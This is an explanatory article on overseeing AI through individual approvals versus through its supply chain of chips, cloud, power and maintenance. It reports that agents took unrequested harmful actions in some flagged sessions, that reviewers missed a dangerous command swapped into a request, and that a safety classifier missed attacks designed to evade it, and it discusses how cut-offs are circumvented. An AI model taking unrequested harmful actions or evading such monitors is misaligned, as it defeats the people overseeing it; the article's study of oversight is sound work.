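# Overseeing AI through its support chain or through its individual decisions

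## Decision points, support chains and how they differ

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people check, limit or stop what an AI system does. In decision-point oversight, a person or a program reviews a single output or action and approves or blocks it. A bank does this when an employee signs off each loan that an AI system recommends. In support-chain oversight, someone grants, sets conditions on, monitors or withdraws something the system needs to keep working, such as chips, electricity, network connections, hosting, software updates, spare parts or maintenance staff. A government exercises this kind of oversight when it refuses an export licence for AI chips.

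### One booking, traced backwards

Both kinds of control appear in ChatGPT Work, the part of OpenAI's assistant that carries out tasks. On paid plans it can operate a web browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the example of finding an appointment at a motor-vehicle office and preparing the booking. The assistant finds a slot and fills in what it can, then stops at the decision point, where the user approves or refuses the booking. OpenAI designed it to seek confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something.

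It takes many suppliers to put that question on the screen. The website has to accept the visit, and some sites block automated browsers. OpenAI has to keep the user's account open and the model running. The model needs a data centre, which OpenAI may not own. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are Nvidia B200s and B300s with the combined capacity of about 1.02 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measure. It also estimates that the computing equipment has 824 megawatts of power. A third company, Crusoe, develops and operates the site, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The electricity comes partly from natural gas burned on site and partly from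 the Texas grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Further back in the chain, there are fewer companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, puts a single firm's share of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, at about 86 percent. Three companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip fabrication is 92 percent, though that figure comes from a 2021 source. The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuit patterns.

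The table follows the booking from the screen to the factory.

| Link | Who holds it | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The user | Approve or refuse this booking |
| Website | The motor-vehicle office | Block or admit automated browsers |
| Account and model | OpenAI, and an administrator if the account belongs to an employer | Suspend the account, switch off the feature, change the model |
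| Cloud capacity | Oracle | Decline to rent, meter use, suspend service |
| Data centre | Crusoe | Disconnect equipment, refuse entry |
| Power | Grid operator, gas suppliers, permitting authorities | Refuse a connection or permit, interrupt supply |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, and governments that license exports | Refuse a sale or set terms for it |
| Memory and packaging | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory, mainly TSMC for packaging | Turn down or delay an order |
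| Chip factory and its tools | TSMC and ASML | Refuse to manufacture, refuse to sell or service machines |

The right-hand column lists what each party can do, though a contract or law may forbid it. Showing the chain as a single line is also a simplification. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the industry as a network, in which Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators for their own cloud services. Blocking the route through Nvidia would therefore leave others open.

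### Blocking an action and removing a support

Military and legal writers describe a human who takes a direct part in a process as "in the loop", and one who oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself as "on the loop" (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The booking puts the user in the loop. For connected apps such as email, the user can let ChatGPT approve low-risk actions automatically. The software may also deny some sensitive requests without asking anybody, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. So decision-point oversight does not always involve a person, and users can often choose how much of it to do themselves.

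The same help page shows the practical difference between the two placements. Changing an app's permission setting only changes when ChatGPT has to ask, and the app stays connected. To end access, the user must disconnect the account. ChatGPT can then no longer reach it through that connection, whatever the permission setting.

A decision-point control can be very selective, stopping an unwanted use while leaving others alone. For example, the user can refuse Tuesday's appointment and accept Wednesday's. But it works only on actions that reach the reviewer, and only if the reviewer judges them well, which human reviewers often fail to do under time pressure. Support-chain control doesn't require judging individual actions, and it can also restrain someone who would never install an approval step. But it is blunt, since cutting the power at Abilene to stop one harmful task would also stop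 everything else running there.

### Four things a controller can do

A party that holds a link in the support chain can refuse supply, attach conditions to it, observe its use, or withdraw it later. These actions require different things of that party, though people often call them all "control".

The simplest way to oversee AI through its support chain is to refuse supply, as when a chip maker declines an order or a government denies a licence. A supplier loses little revenue by refusing one buyer when others are waiting, because it can sell them the same parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out, and that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

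A supplier that attaches conditions can sell its product and still keep some control. For example, a cloud company can require customers to prove who they are before they rent processors, which is called a know-your-customer check. More ambitious proposals build the condition into the chip. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose tamper-proof caps on the number of calculations that hardware will perform. Such caps need a meter on the chip that its owner cannot falsify. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that these meters still require research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into enough machines.

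Observation is much further along. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, how the chips connect and how much power they draw, in order to bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari rates this as deployable now. However, no provider can see what a customer does with another provider or on machines the customer owns. Observation also stops nothing unless somebody acts on the records.

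Withdrawal comes after the user has started to depend on the supply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that whoever possesses a chip can shut others out by disconnecting it from the network or the power. In practice, cloud companies do this by using software to block network access. The possibility of withdrawal also gives many conditions their force, because a customer who breaks them could lose the service. A supplier that has sold a chip outright and kept no technical control over it cannot withdraw it, though it can still refuse future orders.

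### What the user is running, and where

How much a withdrawal achieves depends on what the user is doing with the equipment. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model. For example, OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT before release, and every booking after that is inference. The same hardware can do both. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports that OpenAI uses the servers at Abilene to train and deploy models. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic's model was running on a million Amazon chips, most of them doing inference.

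A controller who wants to prevent the training of a new model without switching off existing ones therefore needs a way to tell training from use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a physical difference between them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data about how to adjust it, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. An inspector could allow a group of, say, 128 chips to have fast connections among themselves but only a very slow one to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

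Where the model runs also affects who can cut off access to it. In a cloud-only deployment, the model stays in data centres and users reach it over a network, as with the booking. In an edge deployment, it runs on the user's own device, such as a drone that recognises objects with an onboard chip and no radio link. The data centre's owner can cut off a cloud user within moments but has no control over the drone. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters the developer has published, without relying on the developer's servers.

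The last distinction is between stock and flow. A stock is what the user already holds, such as a warehouse of chips or spare parts, and a flow must keep arriving, such as electricity or rented computing. The same object can be a stock for one company and a flow for another, as the processors at Abilene are for Oracle and OpenAI. The same is true in New Carlisle, Indiana, where, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon owns the chips in a 1,037-megawatt data centre and Anthropic uses them. If Nvidia stopped selling to Oracle, Abilene would keep working until its equipment wore out or became outdated, whereas OpenAI would lose the site at once if Oracle suspended its access.

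### Where the ideas came from

The general theory of this kind of power comes from the study of finance and the internet. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, begin with the sanctions the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018, many of which hit foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. They attribute this reach to the shape of economic networks. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections, because a service with more users is worth more and central routing is cheaper. Traffic ends up flowing through a few hubs, and leaving a hub is hard unless many others leave at once.

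A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everybody. The state can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Of the four actions above, observation belongs to the panopticon effect and the other three belong to the chokepoint effect.

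Having a hub on its territory does not by itself enable a state to collect information through it or cut other states out. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could do both in financial messaging, where banks around the world depend on a single service called SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could oblige the central companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other states out. Farrell and Newman also exclude from their argument ordinary commodity markets with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. The same limit applies to AI, where a chokepoint is a link that most users must pass through and that few parties control. ASML's machines fit that description, but natural gas generally does not.

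Sastry and colleagues made the corresponding case for AI hardware in 2024. They argued that compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, suits governance because of four properties. It is detectable, since large-scale AI needs thousands of chips, a large building and a great deal of power. Epoch AI, for example, used satellite and drone images, permits and company statements to follow the Abilene site from the clearing of land in May 2024 to the estimated opening of the last two buildings in November 2026. Compute is also excludable, because two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few firms make it.

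These are properties of hardware, and they apply less strongly to trained models. Sastry and colleagues rated trained models low on detectability, since a copy needs relatively little compute and can run on computers nobody is monitoring. They concluded that regulators should also act "upstream", on the inputs to development, before there are copies to find. They still expected rules on deployment to be part of any regime, and conceded that small-scale uses, including specialised military AI, would need other approaches.

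Quantifiability is also limited in practice because, as Ansari notes, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. The concentration of suppliers may not last either, so *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to preserve it by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment.

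Designers of oversight need to consider whether controls work better on the support chain or on individual decisions, and against whom. A control that restrains a careless employee may not stop a customer who lies about its identity, and one that stops such a customer may fail against an army with its own chips and engineers.

Some organisations already oversee AI through both its support chain and its individual decisions. An employer using ChatGPT can keep approval prompts for individual actions and also switch off an app for the whole workspace. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* describes control over a military AI system's design as complementary to monitoring during operations, though it doubts that an operator under extreme time pressure can reliably overrule individual decisions.

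## Human review of individual decisions: what it catches and misses

A bank employee who signs off on the loans an AI system recommends can stop a bad one only if they have time to look at the application, information beyond the recommendation, the competence to spot a mistake, and the authority to overrule the system. Refusing must also lead to a real alternative, such as a second assessment by hand. If any of these conditions is missing, the employee may sign every loan without influencing which loans the bank makes.

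### How reviewers lose the power to change an outcome

The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, leaves its operator very little time. The operator certifies the target, and moments later the gun fires hundreds of rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who described the job as pressing a button at close to the limit of human reaction speed.

Poor information contributed to the collision of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. Steering control had accidentally shifted from one station to another, and the crew became confused. The Navy blamed the crew, but DiNapoli points out that the National Transportation Safety Board also faulted the touch-screen steering system, whose design had made such errors more likely.

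*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collects similar cases from civilian life. Boeing expected pilots of the 737 MAX to step in when the plane's automatic stabiliser control went wrong, but it had told them little about the system and trained them inadequately. Pilots struggled to override it in two fatal crashes. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

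A reviewer with formal authority may also hesitate to use it, because overruling a machine that later proves right can damage their career. Reviewers are also less likely to overrule a machine when they have no good alternative. A welfare official who can only accept the computed benefit or leave the claimant with nothing will usually accept it.

### Approving each action or interrupting a running system

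A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can interrupt. The difference matters most when the person stops paying attention, because the work then continues unless each action needs their approval.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tend to move from approval to supervision as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure is above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

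Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often users catch something dangerous.

Supervision works best when people can undo mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents on its public interface, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Weapons are different. DiNapoli cites research on defensive weapons that react within seconds, so their supervisors may be unable to prevent a mistaken engagement but can shut the weapon down before another.

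### Automation bias and approval by habit

People who review a machine's output often accept it even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology* and described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists looked at 50 mammograms and rated them with the help of suggested ratings, some of which were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

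Automation bias is harder to measure outside an experiment. Police in Durham, England, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendation. The EDPS treats this as a classic case, but frequent agreement doesn't prove bias, since officers would also often agree with an accurate tool.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act. This doesn't necessarily mean that they review carelessly. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though plans also leave more room for disagreement. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

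Anthropic tested what reviewers miss in a controlled study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on a coding task and answered permission requests during it. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

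Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

The testers had less at stake than a developer working on real code, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product needs fewer interruptions. But its data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

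Anthropic's classifier, which also reviews individual decisions, makes mistakes too. It missed 12 percent of the attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

### How many decisions one person can review

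Review time grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If a system makes 1,000 proposals a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 8.3 hours, slightly more than a full working day even with no breaks.

| Proposals a day | Hours of review at 30 seconds each | Full-time reviewers (8-hour day) | Seconds per proposal with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.04 | 28.8 |
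| 10,000 | 83.3 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 833 | 104 | 0.3 |

An organisation with 10,000 proposals to review could hire eleven reviewers. A bank may be able to afford that for mortgages, but few companies would pay that many people to check a programming agent's routine commands. An organisation with one reviewer must either give each proposal three seconds or leave most of them unread.

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 proposals are harmful and that one person checks a random selection for 30 seconds each. In eight hours the reviewer can check 960 proposals, which will include about one of the ten harmful ones on average. A reviewer who recognises harmful proposals only as often as Anthropic's testers did would stop about one in 77 of all the harmful proposals. The testers' rate may not apply to other work, but even a perfect reviewer would stop only about one in ten.

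Random selection is wasteful, so it is better to have a program pick out the risky proposals. If the program forwards a tenth of all proposals, the reviewer is back to 1,000 a day but never sees a harmful proposal that the program misclassifies as routine. The EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle, and may not hand a case over even when they register high uncertainty.

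Military targeting raises the same problem, with less time for review. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Drone operators in Ukraine already describe more engagements than they can meaningfully review, according to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Jamming also regularly cuts the link between operator and drone, so the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on to a target hundreds of metres away.

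### What the US directive and the EU AI Act require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States has described the quoted phrase as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

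Other parts of the directive are more concrete:

- Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.
- The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off.
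- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons or for certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles.

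It isn't always clear which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the directive leaves open whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

DiNapoli identifies a larger gap in the directive, which covers weapons but not separate software that recommends what to attack. Israel has used such a system, called the Gospel, to suggest targets in Gaza to human analysts. If the US military used one, an officer might approve every target while relying on software that had gone through none of the directive's tests.

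A US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has also endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

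Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules for these uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

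Together these articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither they nor the US directive set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum caseload. An organisation could therefore appoint a qualified overseer and still send that person 10,000 cases a day.

### Should control move to the design stage?

Some military writers conclude that people should exercise most of their control before a weapon is used. A Modern War Institute article gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. If cues such as the van's movements are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. In either case, someone has to decide how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid killing civilians, and the article argues that this decision belongs in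 doctrine and design. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, and would no longer be the main safeguard on individual strikes.

The argument is convincing on how to balance the two kinds of error, which soldiers should not have to decide for themselves under fire. It is less convincing on judging an individual van, because a soldier may see something the model has no data on, such as children climbing out. System-wide failures also take time to detect. If the share of mistaken strikes doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a supervisor would expect two mistakes in 50 strikes instead of one, and could hardly tell that from bad luck.

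The Lieber Institute article proposes a more specific form of advance control. Commanders would divide a map of the battlefield into cells and set a limit on autonomy in each one for a fixed period. A drone could attack certain targets on its own in an empty cell, but would need a higher safety rating or direct human control near a hospital. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so jamming would not remove the limits, and it would switch to its most restrictive mode when the period ended. Investigators could later check who classified a cell and why. The weakness is that people move, so a family may take shelter in a cell an hour after an officer marks it as empty. The article concedes that keeping the map right is "the real work".

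DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues for "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners brought into international talks in 2014. He considers control meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise control when they design and test a system, operate it or supervise it, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. He rejects the claim that people can't control machines that process more data than a person can, arguing that a conductor directs an orchestra without playing every instrument.

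This puts him closer to the other two writers than the name of his standard suggests, because all three accept that much of the control can come before use. They disagree with many campaigners about whether this earlier control can replace the power to intervene. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have all defined human control as including some ability to intervene. DiNapoli considers these definitions too narrow, partly because many countries already use defensive weapons that leave no time to intervene. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its targets. The United States has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control as an international standard.

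The evidence on automation bias weakens the case for relying on a hurried operator, but it does not show that design controls work better in war. None of these writers measures whether they do.

### What case-by-case review adds

When the same tool can be used lawfully or unlawfully depending on the facts of the case, only reviewing individual decisions can tell the two uses apart. A drone can lawfully attack a tank or unlawfully attack an ambulance. It needs the same chips, batteries and updates for both, so a supplier can't prevent one attack without preventing the other. Designers can program it to avoid ambulances, but they can't foresee every situation. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Both judgments depend on who is present at the time of the attack.

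Review can also be worthwhile even when it corrects few errors. DiNapoli cites nine roles that legal scholars have identified for humans in automated decisions. Besides correcting errors, they include giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and taking responsibility for it. This last role can be unfair to reviewers, however, if an organisation blames them for decisions they never had the time or authority to change.

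People harmed by an automated decision also need someone to appeal to. EU data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention, and to contest the result, in many cases where a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. Reviewers work under much better conditions in appeals than in routine approval, because the person appealing can supply facts the system lacked and the reviewer sees only disputed cases. If 1 percent of 10,000 applicants appeal, one reviewer has almost five minutes per appeal, instead of three seconds per application. Appeals work for loans, grades and benefits, where an organisation can still reverse the decision, but they cannot help someone a weapon has killed.

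## What determines whether withdrawing support works

A government that wants to stop an AI service can order the cloud company hosting it to suspend the account. The order achieves little if the service also runs on another company's machines, or if its operator can find a new host within a week. The order may also take innocent customers offline, and they may have no way to challenge it.

Five tests help to predict how well such a control will work, whether it applies to cloud accounts, chips or spare parts:

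- Coverage: what share of the user's supply passes through the controlled link?
- Time to effect: how long after the withdrawal does the user lose the capability?
- Selectivity: how much of the unwanted use does the withdrawal stop, and how much other use does it stop as well?
- Substitution: how soon can the user get the same thing elsewhere?
- Accountability: who decides to withdraw support, and who can contest the decision?

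### How much supply passes through the link

*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, describes the two extremes of coverage. Whoever controls a channel holds a chokepoint if a critical supply reaches a country only through that foreign-controlled channel, but nobody holds one if the country can get the supply through several channels.

Most markets lie in between. Economists often measure their concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The supply-chain paper *Artificial Intelligence* calculates the index for each layer of the AI industry. Cloud computing scores 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven firms. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000.

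Coverage is therefore easiest to achieve far back in the supply chain, but controls there also take longest to affect the user. Stopping the sale of lithography machines doesn't switch off existing chips. The index also counts companies, while a government may have authority over several of them at once, so it could have high coverage of a cloud market in which no single provider does.

The last few percent of coverage matter a great deal. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a powerful country that threatens to cut others off from its inputs, and find that it has much more power when it controls 95 percent of an input than when it controls 85 percent. Suppose the target normally buys 10 percent of world supply. If 15 percent lies outside the powerful country's control, the target could in principle buy all it needs there. If only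 5 percent does, the target could replace at most half of what it lost. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and countries aligned with it often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that other countries use, which helps explain why the United States and its partners use finance for coercion so often.

### How long a stock lasts

A user who owns chips or spare parts can carry on for some time after a supplier stops selling. The following model is an illustration of how long, and not a forecast:

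C(t) = s/λ + (C0 − s/λ)e^(−λt)

C0 is the stock on the day of the cut-off, and C(t) is the stock left after t years. The loss rate, λ (lambda), is the fraction of the remaining stock that fails or wears out each year. Leakage, s, is the number of units that still reach the user each year, for example through smugglers. The constant e is about 2.718.

Each year, the user loses λ times the remaining stock and gains s. As the stock shrinks, so do the yearly losses, until they equal the gains and the stock stays at s/λ. The second part of the formula is the gap between the starting stock and that level, which shrinks toward zero over time.

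With a loss rate of 20 percent a year (λ = 0.2) and no leakage, a stock of 100 units falls to 81.9 after one year, because the losses apply continuously to whatever is left. If the user needs at least 40 units to do anything useful, the stock will be enough for about 4.6 years.

Now suppose that 10 units a year leak through. The user's stock settles at 10/0.2 = 50 and never drops to 40. With leakage of 5 units a year, the stock does reach 40, but only after about eight years. Leakage of 8 or more units a year keeps the user going indefinitely, because 8 is 20 percent of 40.

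With a pure flow, such as rented computing, there is no stock to run down and capacity falls to zero at once.

The loss rate for AI chips is uncertain. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses nearly seven years of records on 19,319 graphics processors in Titan, an American supercomputer. About 22 percent of them had one of the two main types of failure. SpaceDaily cites a study by Meta that found a much higher annual rate, 9 percent, on hardware used for its Llama model. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2 and 5 percent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

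The table shows the model's results for these figures, assuming a starting stock of 100, a minimum useful level of 40, no leakage, and that every failure is permanent.

| Basis for the loss rate | λ per year | Years until the stock falls to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, 22 percent over seven years | 0.035 | 26 |
| Meta, 9 percent a year | 0.09 | 10 |
| The illustration above | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| IBM, 2 percent a month | 0.24 | 3.8 |
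| IBM, 5 percent a month | 0.62 | 1.5 |

The Titan rate is probably too low, because it assumes that every processor ran for all seven years. The IBM rates are too high for an owner who can still get repairs, but they suggest that withdrawing maintenance along with new chips could shorten the wait considerably. An owner without vendor support could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines.

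Other evidence suggests that chips can last a long time. Goedecke notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 95 percent of Titan's best-cooled processors survived for three years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke concedes that newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable.

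Leakage also weakens the control more when chips wear out slowly. At Titan's rate, a user could stay above 40 units by adding only 1.4 a year. Fortune (2025) reports that the black market is expected to keep filling gaps in China's supply of AI chips, and even modest smuggling could matter if the chips last for decades.

However, a chip may stop being useful before it breaks. Epoch AI measured how long five recent chip designs went from release to their last known use in training a frontier model (one of the ten largest by training compute). The median was 3.9 years. A user who wants to compete at the frontier therefore needs ever more old chips, so the minimum useful level in the model rises. For someone who only wants to keep running an existing AI model, that level does not rise, and better algorithms can lower it.

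### How soon a substitute arrives

The damage from withdrawing an input depends on how much the user's other inputs rely on it. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models the world trade network. In the model, power depends on how easily buyers and sellers can find new partners and on how much inputs complement each other. Processors and memory, for example, are close complements, so a data centre that can't get memory for its new processors can't use them, even with plenty of electricity and floor space.

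Users find more alternatives as time passes. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) distinguishes the short run, when a disruption spreads through the supply network before anybody can respond, from longer periods, when countries buy inputs elsewhere and redirect what they still produce. This ability reduces the power of the country that caused the disruption.

How long it takes to replace a supplier varies by product. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists as factors switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity and to test a new supplier's product before relying on it. A cloud customer whose software runs on several providers' machines might move within days. A chipmaker that loses its only source of lithography machines may need many years.

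The effect of withdrawing support depends on whether the user loses the capability before a substitute arrives. In the example without leakage, the stock falls to 40 after 4.6 years. If a new supplier starts before then and delivers 8 units a year, the user never loses the capability. If the supplier appears after seven years and replaces the losses quickly, the withdrawal interrupts the user's work for about 2.4 years. Such an interruption may still be worthwhile, for example if the aim is to delay a weapon until a war ends or defences are ready.

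A fast control can also achieve less than a slow one. Suspending a cloud account takes effect at once, but if the customer finds another provider in three days, the suspension delays them by only three days.

### Who else loses, and who can object

Withdrawing support can affect innocent users because the link may serve many people at once, like the power supply to a data centre, or because the controller may misjudge who is doing what.

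Mistakes are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of a cloud provider's 1,000 customers are breaking the rules. The provider's checks catch 9 of them and wrongly flag only 1 percent of the others, which is about 10 customers. If the provider suspends everyone it flags, about half of the suspended customers will have done nothing wrong.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the billing and technical data cloud providers already have can probably show whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers can't verify details such as the kind of training data used. They could therefore identify very large training runs fairly well, but would struggle to tell a model for designing vaccines from one for designing pathogens.

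These errors make accountability important. Public Knowledge's *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021) warns that people cut off by a dominant online platform may have no recourse. A lack of alternatives makes withdrawal effective, but it also makes a mistaken withdrawal very harmful. The danger grows when governments rely on companies to enforce rules against other businesses. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo says this approach could help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

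Giving the customer a hearing before the cut-off would be fairer, but it would also give a dishonest customer time to copy its model elsewhere. A provider could instead suspend the account and have an independent reviewer check the decision within days. That would work for a research project that can wait a few days, but not for a hospital that depends on the service.

### When suppliers should police their customers

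Governments often make companies check other people's conduct. Airlines, for example, must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should punish private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation but didn't. He focused mainly on lawyers and accountants, whose clients often can't complete a fraud without them.

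Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter the people who commit it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
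4. Legal rules can lead gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

A cloud company's customer may want to train a model that the law prohibits. Direct penalties may work if the customer is an established company with offices and assets in the country. They are much weaker against a customer who uses a false identity, lives abroad or has no money to pay a fine, so the case for involving the cloud company is strongest for these customers.

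The cloud company has good reason to catch customers who don't pay, but less reason to look for prohibited training, because it earns money from the training and other people suffer most of the harm. It has even less reason to look if it owns part of the AI developer or is the developer. Heim and colleagues note that much of the most advanced research takes place at large cloud companies or in partnership with them, and argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its own use of its data centres as an internal matter.

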